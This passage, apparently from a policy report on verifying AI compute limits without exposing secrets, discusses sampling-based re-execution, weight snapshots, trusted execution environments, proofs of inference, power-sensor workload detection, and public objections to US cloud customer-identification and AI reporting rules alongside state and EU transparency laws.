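This gives about 95% for *f* = 1% and *n* = 300. The value of *f* depends on how much computing the sample is drawn from. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8% of a year's work, and 37 reruns would be enough for 95%. The same run would be only 0.04% of a year's work by all the AI chips in the world. Even then, about 7,600 reruns a year would be enough, assuming segments of equal size, so almost all of the world's computing could go uninspected.

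The formula works only if the record is complete. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared work follows the rules, and checking that no work goes undeclared. Lifland makes the same division for audits of AI companies. Re-execution helps only with declared work, so a treaty would also need a way to account for every chip and all of its time.

The formula also assumes that every segment that breaks the rule fails the test. If the test catches only half of them, the Verifier needs 600 reruns instead of 300. Honest segments can fail too, because of small differences in the chips' arithmetic. If that happened to one honest segment in 1,000, a program of 7,600 reruns would produce about eight false failures a year, and after each one the Verifier would want to see more. Making the work exactly repeatable therefore protects secrets and makes the check more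 accurate. At a workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that addresses this problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from FAR.AI, the research organization that co-hosted the event.

In this check, personal data, trade secrets and state secrets may all enter the trusted cluster, but none should leave it. The Verifier still learns how many segments the operator records and when, which shows how busy the site is. The operator could hide this by sending hashes at a constant rate and filling quiet periods with dummy records. The cluster itself is a bigger worry because it holds readable copies of model weights and conversations while it works. Few people could leak them, but a spy would know where to find them.

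### Weight snapshots

Under Shavit's monitoring design, chips would record snapshots of whatever part of the model's weights is in their memory at that moment. A chip could log a hash instead of the weights themselves, and a hash is typically 32 bytes long regardless of the model's size. The company would keep a transcript of each run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

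When inspectors find a hashed snapshot on a chip, the company must provide the matching hashed transcript. The two sides then securely check that retraining from the transcript would produce the logged weights. This check builds on "proof-of-learning", a method other researchers proposed in 2021 for showing that someone carried out a training run. Shavit wants inspectors to be able to detect a violation from the past few months.

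The detection formula applies to chips as well as segments. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips and left a snapshot on each, an inspector who examined 300 random chips would find at least one snapshot about 95% of the time.

Snapshots protect a developer's weights, data and settings, as well as any personal data in the training set, because inspectors see only hashes. What inspectors do learn depends on the rule they are checking. Shavit's examples are total compute, the presence of certain kinds of training data, the share of training that used reinforcement learning, and scores on capability tests. Proving compliance with a rule about compute discloses a number that rivals could use to estimate the model's size, while proving compliance with a rule about data discloses something about how the model was trained. Inspectors also learn how many chips the company has,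 since they need the total to draw a fair sample. For a military site, the chip count might be the most important secret.

Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote in 2023, and many lacked the necessary security features. Millions more have followed. Owners may have to replace some of these chips or rely on external equipment.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, though several would work better together. The table shows how well each would keep secrets.

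| Layer | What it can protect | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Models, data and code, because the chip logs only traces for confidential analysis | The number of chips; everything else if the maker or an attacker can defeat the chip's security |
| Network taps | All three kinds of secret, but only if the analysis stays confidential | The volume and timing of traffic; its content if the tap or analysis fails |
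| Power and other analog sensors | The wording of conversations and the values of weights, which a coarse reading does not capture | Working hours, load and perhaps the type of job, which can be trade or state secrets |
| Whistleblower programs | Unrelated secrets, if the program is narrow and private | Whatever an employee chooses to include |
| Interviews | Topics that the agreed questions leave out | Slips and unguarded answers; personal data of the staff |
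| National intelligence | Nothing, since the spying state decides what to collect | Anything its agencies can find |

Intelligence gathering does nothing to protect confidential information, but rivals will spy on each other with or without a treaty. Interviews are the oldest of these methods and the hardest to limit to compliance, because the engineer answering the questions also knows about the rest of the job. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

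Extra layers improve detection but also create more ways for secrets to leak. As an invented example, suppose each of six layers independently has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of causing a serious leak. The chance that all six miss the violation is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, so together they detect it 98% of the time. The chance of at least one serious leak is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A government that cares more about leaks than about cheating would want fewer layers than a negotiating partner with the opposite priority.

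### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment seals off part of a chip and encrypts the data there, so the machine's operator can't read it. This protects a user's conversation from the company running the computer, and a developer's weights from the cloud provider that hosts them. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it loaded. A checker could use the attestation to confirm that an approved model was running without seeing the model.

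Companies already use the technique to protect customers' privacy. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a Google document of November 2025 on Private AI Compute, a service in which a machine receives its credentials only after its attestation matches the expected values. At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, described audits that use the technique to hide the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. Governments have their own reasons to want this, because some tests might contain classified material, for example on biological weapons.

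Two weaknesses matter for treaties. Users must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they protect the encryption keys. The protection is also limited against someone with physical access and sophisticated equipment, and a government has both in its own data centers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale work with the leading models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Even a perfect version would leave some facts visible from outside, such as when the chip is busy and how much data goes in and out.

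### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof does not require the checker to trust the company's chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic staff built with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. The company running a model first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one exact set of weights. For each answer, it can then produce a proof that those weights generated the text. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor without learning anything about the weights.

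The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
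| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Chip time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

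An overhead of 70 to 95 times would be ruinous if a company had to prove every answer, but random sampling makes it affordable. Proving the 30,000 requests in the earlier sampling example, at full length, takes

30,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 279,000 seconds,

or a little over three days on a single H100. A larger model would need more chips or more time, but a leading developer would hardly notice the cost.

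Length is a harder limit. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that a request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Many conversations are longer than that, and an AI agent that works for hours produces far more. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main guarantees, but it does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

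FlashProve protects the model's weights, which are a trade secret. It does less for personal data, because it assumes the checker is the user, who already has the conversation. A regulator in the user's place would have to see the text or would need an extended proof that hid it as well. The checker also normally has to know the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, to know which calculation the proof covers. Meta publishes Llama's design, but developers of closed models usually keep theirs secret.

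Anthropic hopes that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. But a valid proof gives no evidence about the other chips in the building. To rule out training, a Verifier would have to add up the inference the site could account for and show that it used nearly all of the site's capacity. The Verifier would learn from that total how much business the company does.

Methods that need less computation than a full proof give up some certainty or some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to a record of the whole calculation and then opens random parts of it. Each check is less certain than a full proof, but repeated checks raise the odds of detection. The opened parts reveal some of the numbers inside the calculation to the checker,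 so a careful company would limit how many it opens.

Other methods protect the prompt by processing it in encrypted form, or by splitting it among several parties that compute the answer together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds checks on these methods and notes that both add significant overhead to ordinary computing. That overhead makes them better suited to a bank with a few very sensitive questions than to a chatbot with a billion users.

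### A test with a current sensor

Sensors measure so little that most secrets never reach the checker. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that an AI processor drew, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and needs no connection to the circuit. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone. The model flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

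The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One event is too few to establish a rate. On standard statistical assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from one false alarm every hour and a half to one every two weeks. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and the measured rate held, the site would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A Verifier would have to combine readings from many chips or wait for a longer pattern, which would slow detection. Investigating each alarm would quickly expose everything the sensor was designed not to reveal.

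The method also relies on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the operator leaves out a permitted activity, such as idling, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly and the error is obvious. If the recording wrongly includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training. Someone the Verifier trusts must therefore watch the site while the reference recording is made, and that person may learn more in those few hours than the sensor reveals in a year.

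A current sensor does not read anyone's conversations, so it protects individuals' privacy better than the other technical methods do. It protects weights and code nearly as well if its readings are coarse. Its weakness is that the raw current shows when the machines are busy, although the Verifier needs only a label such as "inference". A defense ministry could object to that even if a company did not. At the May workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on power measurements that would sort jobs into broad classes without leaking secrets.

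### From prototypes to data centers

These trials used one model or a modest amount of equipment, but a treaty would have to cover millions of chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale, although recent advances are making them technically feasible. The field is young. About 40 people attended what *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. The AViD workshop, which FAR.AI ran with the Center for AI Safety, drew more than 100.

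Some of the work has moved from papers to hardware. Amodo (an engineering company), RAND and Lucid Computing were recruiting in May 2026 to build prototypes of verification systems. Lui credits Amodo with some of the recent technical progress on inference-only verification. Proofs and reruns of training are less developed, and the workshop's organizers list them as a direction for future research. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are studying proofs of how much computing a training run used.

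David (in Somerville) sees verification tools as the way to switch data centers back on during a training pause, which gives governments a practical reason to pay for this work. If the tools were late, negotiators under pressure to reopen the sites might settle for inspectors who can read everything.

At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal that would save time by avoiding new equipment inside the data center. The Verifier would send the chips tasks that fill their memory, or require a cryptographic proof that they had erased it, and infer from the replies what else the chips could be doing. The Verifier would not use the contents of users' conversations, but it would still see the chips' memory capacity and the times of the tests.

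### Who has to trust the hardware

A check requires the Verifier to trust that the equipment gives true answers, and the Prover to trust that it sends out nothing else. Whoever builds the equipment could make it give false answers or leak other information.

Under a domestic law, this may be manageable. An American company and an American agency both already rely on Nvidia's chips, and the company can sue if the agency misuses the data. Attestations signed by the chip would probably satisfy both. Between the United States and China, the same attestation would come from a chip whose American designer also manages the keys. Chinese officials might fear a hidden channel to American intelligence, while American officials would worry that Chinese engineers could tamper with a chip in a building that China controls. If the chips were made in China, these suspicions would be reversed.

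According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, attestations from chips inside an adversary's data center are probably not enough on their own against a state. External measurements are probably harder to manipulate in some respects, because the Verifier can supply or inspect the instrument. Baker and colleagues also see advantages in separate devices, which engineers can design for security from the start and attach to existing chips.

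Building a device that two rivals both trust is still difficult. Publishing the design lets each side look for flaws but does not prove that a particular device matches it. The parties could make a large batch together, choose some at random to take apart, and install the rest. If one device in 100 had a hidden transmitter, taking apart 300 would find at least one with 95% probability, provided that the engineers recognized it. The formula used for detecting a dishonest operator thus also applies to a dishonest supplier. But sampling could miss a single bad device, so it would do little to reassure a state that fears having even one in its most sensitive building.

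The checks also require some trust in people. Technicians have to install, repair and replace the equipment. Each visit lets them see the site, and the host has to decide whether a sensor reported as broken really is.

### When one bit is too much

Even a device that everyone trusts to release only "pass" or "fail" may be unacceptable to a military. As with weights and conversations, a limit on how much can leak protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit a day, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take 22 billion years. Stealing a one-page summary of a training data mixture, at around 20,000 bits, would take 55 years, and the summary would be obsolete by then.

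Military secrets can be much smaller than corporate ones. A single bit can reveal whether a code-breaking cluster is running at full capacity tonight, or whether a command has moved to a war footing. Limiting how much information a device releases therefore protects companies almost completely, but a state also has to consider what that information is.

How much a check reveals depends on the question asked. Suppose a Verifier could ask every month whether a site had performed more than a certain number of operations, choosing a new number each time. If the site's monthly total stayed the same, 20 answers would distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possible levels of activity. A treaty can prevent this by fixing the question in advance. If both sides then expect the site to pass 99 times in 100, most answers only confirm what they already expected, and each answer carries an average of only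 0.08 bits.

Missing answers can also reveal information. If a base passes a check every Monday for two years and then suspends the checks, its rival can infer that something has changed, perhaps days before an attack. The treaty could allow a number of unexplained suspensions each year, and the military could use some at random to hide the ones that mattered. But the Verifier could not rule out cheating during any suspension.

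A government also has to consider what happens if the device wrongly reports a violation. It must either accept the accusation, which could bring sanctions, or open the site to clear its name, which would reveal what the device was meant to protect. The less the device reveals, the less evidence there is to settle a dispute over its result. Inspections of nuclear warheads have raised the same problem, because those tests also reveal very little. Negotiators could agree to run a second test with different equipment before anyone enters the site.

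Monitoring equipment can do harm without sending any data out. A tap in the path between chips might slow them down or interrupt them, and a military would not want a rival's device in that position during a crisis. A sensor clipped around a cable is safer in this respect, so a state may have a good reason to refuse a tap but accept a sensor. If it refuses every device under any terms, its rival has grounds to suspect that secrecy is an excuse.

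### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Most of these methods depend on cryptography, and AI has begun to find flaws in it. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) explains two results from the model Claude Mythos that Anthropic published in July 2026. One is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improves an attack on a version of AES, a common encryption standard, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than full AES. Neither breaks full AES, and none of the verification proposals described here is known to depend on HAWK.

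In December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) addressed weaknesses that the companies had found and reported to the American government. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Until more details are available, outsiders can't tell whether any verification tool is affected, but they can work out what each tool would lose if its cryptography failed.

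| If this failed | Tools that depend on it | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | Committed records, weight snapshots, FlashProve | A Prover might be able to pass with false records |
| Digital signatures | Attestations from chips, signed sensor readings | Someone could forge a report |
| Encryption | Trusted execution environments, stored records | Outsiders could read the data |

FlashProve relies on hash functions. According to Razzaq, Anthropic says this also makes it secure against quantum computers, which could break many older signature and encryption methods.

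Encryption failures are the most dangerous for secrecy because they can expose old records. A rival can copy an encrypted record today and read it in ten years if someone has found a flaw by then. A broken hash can't expose a model this way because 32 bytes are too few to contain one. At worst, it might help an attacker confirm a guess about a short record or let cheating go unnoticed.

Maverick's weights take up about 200 gigabytes at the four-bit precision that the FlashProve team used, so one 18.78-megabyte proof can hold at most 0.01% of them. Even if the proofs' secrecy failed completely, a thief would need more than 10,000 proofs to recover the whole model. A sample of 30,000 proofs would exceed that number, which is a reason to change the commitment and the model's weights from time to time, or to let each checker see only some of the proofs.

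Negotiators who worry about future discoveries could therefore choose tools that would become less accurate before they leaked secrets. The Verifier would hold only hashes, the Prover would keep the records at home, and a cluster with no network connection would rerun the computations. If someone found a weakness in the mathematics, the two sides might have to replace the hash function and repeat some checks, but neither would obtain the other's weights, user conversations or military plans.

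## What objectors have said about reporting and customer-identification rules

The rules on computing that governments have drafted so far rely on customer records and company reports rather than sealed devices or cryptographic proofs. American agencies usually publish such rules in draft and invite public comments. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published two drafts. The first covered almost everyone who rented a server, and the second would have affected at most 15 companies.

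### A draft that covered almost every cloud customer

The first draft was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29. It combined two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. The second was President Biden's AI order of October 2023.

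Most of the draft concerned customer identification. It applied to any service that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. Providers would have to collect each prospective customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses (the internet addresses used to access the account). They would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would have to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to make the same checks.

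Under the AI part, a provider would have to report to the Bureau when it knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and the training run, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and details of the customer's training and security practices. The Bureau put off deciding how large a model had to be to count as "large".

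The draft already contained concessions. In September 2021 the Bureau had asked for early comments and received 21. Many supported keeping records on customers, and some wanted the rule to cover as many services as possible. Others worried about cost, privacy law and the limits of the 2021 order. In response, the Bureau left out national identification numbers, which it judged unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. It excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers after commenters argued that including them would exceed the order. It also let each provider design its own checks or apply for an exemption.

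The Bureau told people who had raised European and Californian privacy law that it had tried to make the rule consistent with those laws, which it said either did not protect the data in question or had an exemption that applied. It changed the text in response to arguments about cost and legal scope, but mostly offered an assurance in response to those about privacy law. Leaving out identification numbers helped privacy, but the Bureau's stated reason was the burden on providers.

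### The grounds in nine comments

Nine of the comments on the 2024 draft show which costs objectors chose to name. Six are from trade groups:

- the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and cloud companies;
- SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association;
- CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association;
- the Consumer Technology Association (2024);
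- BSA (2024), a software group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle;
- the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose comment is by Voci (2024).

The seventh is a joint letter from CCIA (2024) and ten other associations. The remaining two are a document from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights organization, and *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), from the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group. The sample includes nothing from private citizens, or from cloud companies or AI developers writing for themselves.

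The table counts a ground if the comment gives it as a reason to change the rule. The counts are minimums.

| Ground | Comments | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy | 9 | Providers would have to collect and keep data on ordinary customers |
| Security | 9 | Hackers would give false names, and the stored data would attract more of them |
| Business lost to foreign rivals | 9 | Customers would move to providers that the rule did not cover |
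| Legal authority | 8 | The Bureau lacked the power, or the rule would conflict with an existing law |
| Compliance cost | 6 | Checks would cost far more than the Bureau estimated |
| Trade secrets | 2, and 2 in passing | Customers would have to reveal how they train their models |
| State secrets | 0, and 1 in passing | Foreign governments would not want to share details of their AI projects |

Objectors often raise personal privacy because the identification duty had no minimum size. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a driver's license would not be enough to tell Americans from foreigners, since foreign visitors can get one, so providers would need to see a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Providers that faced audits and penalties would probably keep copies, and a leak could endanger customers who are journalists or dissidents. The Internet Infrastructure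 Coalition thought the definition could cover blogging platforms and cloud storage, and warned against making everyone "get a license to use the Internet".

The Bureau's text was milder than some of these comments suggest. It required providers to verify only foreign customers, and the Bureau asked whether providers should have to delete Americans' data securely. But the text did not explain how a provider could be sure a customer was American without asking for proof, so the objectors' reading was reasonable.

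The most common legal argument was also based on privacy. The US Stored Communications Act bars companies that store or process the public's data from giving customer records to the government unless officials first obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant, with narrow exceptions. The AI reports would have contained such records. BSA found that the name, address, payment details and IP addresses listed in the draft closely matched the information that the Act protects. It argued that the Act also covered the facts about the training run, and that officials would need at least a court order to get them. The Act protects business customers as well as individuals, so this privacy law could have kept a foreign company's training plans from the Bureau.

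Other legal arguments had little to do with secrecy. The Bureau based the rule on a law that lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. CCIA argued that the rule would in practice regulate dealings between Americans, which that law does not allow. It also argued that the rule would interfere with the flow of information across borders, which Congress had expressly exempted. The Consumer Choice Center objected on constitutional grounds because providers would have to notify the government about customers not suspected of any crime.

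On security, objectors argued that the rule would not work. Voci pointed out that it depended on hackers telling the truth about who and where they were. Several groups cited a 2023 report from a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications that concluded identity checks were unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers. CCIA added that providers might have to stop offering free protection against some attacks to pay for the checks. Objectors hardly mentioned state secrets. The closest they came was a remark from the Consumer Technology Association that foreign governments building AI on American clouds might be wary of having their information shared.

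On cost, the groups compared themselves to banks. The Bureau had estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on a review, or roughly 13 to 115 times as much. SIIA took the 5.2% of revenue that American banks had spent on customer checks in 2019 and applied it to the American cloud infrastructure market:

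0.052 × $48.6 billion ≈ $2.5 billion a year.

Neither comparison is strong. The bank reviews in the survey took between 31 and 210 days, so they are not comparable to opening an account for a small server. Voci also warned the government not to compare cloud providers with banks, because banks have global standards for verifying identity and the cloud industry has none. Voci was questioning whether the checks would work, but the same objection weakens the cost estimates of the Chamber's allies.

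Only SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association made a clear argument about trade secrets, and the secrets belonged to cloud providers' customers. A provider can't normally see what a customer is training or how, so it would have to ask the customer before it could complete the report. Both groups expected customers to refuse, because they regard such information as highly sensitive, and to take their business elsewhere. The providers' main concern about secrecy was therefore losing customers. The Consumer Technology Association warned that AI companies might see the rule as "compulsory sharing of trade secrets".

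### What the groups wanted instead

The changes objectors request show their priorities better than the reasons they list. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for changes that would protect customers wherever they lived. It wanted the Bureau to drop the AI reports or limit them to companies not covered by the Stored Communications Act. It also wanted the Bureau to have providers destroy proof of citizenship promptly and keep less data on foreigners for less time.

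Voci, for the Chamber, instead proposed limiting identity checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting those from military allies and trade partners. The second option makes little sense as a privacy measure, because it would exempt a customer in Canada but not one in Brazil, who has the same interest in privacy. It makes a good deal of sense as a way to keep European customers, and Voci described the European Union as the largest primary export market for the United States. The joint letter from CCIA and the other associations likewise asked the Bureau to consider limiting the AI reports to countries of concern, to avoid harming relations with allies.

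The trade groups also preferred an exemption already in the draft, which would let a provider skip the identity checks if the Commerce Secretary approved its program for detecting abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology also saw potential in the exemption in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), provided that the Bureau specified what a program must contain and gave providers due process before revoking an exemption. But such programs work partly by monitoring customers' behavior. The Consumer Choice Center objected to the exemption because it rewarded "voluntary cooperation" with the police, which could encourage providers to hand over more about their customers than the law requires.

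BSA came closest to accepting the Bureau's aim. It wrote that customer identification could play an important role if it concentrated on the most capable models, and suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Foreign customers above that threshold would report their computing use directly to the government, and the provider would only check that they had done so. The government would still learn the size of a foreign company's training run, which is commercially sensitive, but the provider would not have to pass on its customer's secrets. BSA's members sell cloud services and software, and AI developers renting from them might have liked this proposal less. BSA also wanted to cut the retention period from two years to 90 days.

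Microsoft, one of those members, also filed its own comment. In *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, Friedman (2024) reports that the company asked the Bureau to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

The table is not a reliable ranking. People who may later challenge a rule in court have an incentive to list every possible objection in their comments, and privacy is a more attractive argument for a company than its profits. The nine comments also aren't independent. Four of the six trade groups signed the joint letter too, and SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association use nearly the same words to describe what providers can see. Money also affects how much people write. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which had an outside law firm as counsel, submitted 39 pages, while the digital-rights group submitted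 six. Trade secrets may be underrepresented because a company can hardly explain in a public document what it is afraid of revealing. The Bureau accepted confidential submissions but required a public summary of each.

### A draft for 15 companies

The second draft shows what happened to these objections when the Bureau set a high threshold. It appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the American government's official journal, on September 11. It would have applied to anyone in the United States who planned, within six months, to do either of two things:

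- train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire a computing cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The second threshold is about 100,000 chips at the rate for H100s in AI training. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. A hobbyist or a student would have had nothing to report, so most of the privacy objections to the January draft would not have applied. The Stored Communications Act would also have been much less of an obstacle, since the developers would mostly have been reporting on themselves.

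The information companies would report, however, was much closer to the core of their business. They would notify the Bureau every quarter, then have 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, who owned and held their model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. They would have a week to answer any clarifying questions. The Bureau had already collected similar information through a mandatory survey in January 2024.

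The Bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. That law forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The Bureau also asked for advice on how to collect and store the data, which was reasonable because the draft had companies email their first notification, including their plans for the next six months. Developers' trade secrets were protected mainly by keeping the information from the public, but it could still be leaked or stolen from the government.

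The September draft thus gave individuals the protection that advocates of high thresholds promise, and placed the cost on trade secrets instead.

Neither draft was in force when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order that month, which removed the basis for the September 2024 draft and for the AI reports in the January 2024 draft. Trump's own 2021 order on customer identification survived. Republicans had promised the revocation in their 2024 platform on the ground that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so the election settled the matter rather than comments about confidentiality. Conservative critics had also objected to the use of a law on military supplies to collect information about AI.

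### State laws and the right to redact

California came close to adopting its own customer-identification rule in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and IP addresses. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing. Operators would have had to keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

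These duties concerned only customers with enough computing for a run of more than 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million, so unlike the federal draft, they would not have reached ordinary users. Anthropic still asked the legislature to drop them in July 2024, saying that they duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with the safety of developers' models. The federal identification rule was then only a draft. OpenAI opposed the whole bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

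Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he criticized the bill for regulating models based on their cost and size rather than on whether people used them in risky settings. The message did not mention trade secrets or customers' privacy, so the veto is poor evidence that either influenced his decision.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has no customer-identification requirements. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. They do not have to publish how much computing they used for a model.

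SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Requiring this explanation partly addresses the complaint that companies overuse trade secrecy. The law also exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public-records law.

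The wording explicitly protects companies' and governments' secrets, but it protects individuals' privacy only by referring to other laws. A company's plan for managing catastrophic risk contains hardly any personal data, so a privacy clause would have had little to protect, and the difference in wording does not mean legislators cared less about individuals.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees or customers, as well as trade secrets and public safety. State officials could ask for a fuller version, in which the company could redact only what federal law required, so companies could withhold trade secrets from the public but not from the state. Before signing the act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

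Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who sees the full documents can judge whether a company's redactions protect a confidential method or hide something embarrassing, but audits also increase the number of people who know the company's secrets.

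### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computing they used for training. The American state laws do not require this figure. Developers must also document how long the training took and the known or estimated energy consumption, though the Act exempts some open models. They must give this information to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

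The Act limits who can see these facts. Businesses that build products on a model have a right to information about its abilities and limits, but not about its training compute. The public gets a summary of the training data, and the Act's preamble says this summary should take trade secrets into account. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. Under this compromise, a regulator receives the exact training compute total, which would help a competitor estimate the model's size, and is trusted not to leak it.

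Trade secrets were an explicit issue when the Commission prepared a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Google agreed to sign in July 2025, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could slow the development of AI in Europe. He raised copyright and slow approvals in the same passage. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. The final code kept the training-compute figure but made it available only to the authorities, on request. Google's complaint was about the code in general, so it is hard to say how much it influenced this limit.

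### Customer checks as a condition of export

The United States has since brought back customer identification through its export controls. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026 covers Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, and similar chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume it would refuse licenses to sell these chips to China and Macau. The Bureau now decides case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions.

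Two of the conditions concern customers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must describe how the buyer will identify its own customers, to keep prohibited military and intelligence users from reaching the chips remotely, and must list any intended remote cloud users in China, Belarus, Cuba and certain other countries. The Bureau therefore receives names that would have stayed with the cloud provider under the main part of the 2024 draft.

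In 2024, providers faced new duties on sales they were already making. The 2026 paperwork came with a chance to make sales that the government had been refusing, so a chip seller had much less reason to fight it. The disclosure falls mainly on the buyer and its customers abroad, who have little influence in Washington and can avoid it only by giving up the chips.

Another rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster says it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even when the data centers are outside China. Its stated concern is who gets the computing, not how anyone trains a model. To know whether it needs a license, an operator must know who its large customers are and, if a customer is a subsidiary, who owns it. Many operators will have to make the kind of inquiries that the trade groups resisted in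 2024, though only about large Chinese customers rather than everyone who rents a server.

The Bureau issued this as an interim final rule, which American export law allows to take effect before public comment. Companies therefore did not have the same chance to put their objections on record beforehand. The strongest objectors to an export rule may also be the foreign customers it is meant to exclude, who lose access to computing whether or not their secrets stay protected.

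## What governments have accepted and refused in arms inspections

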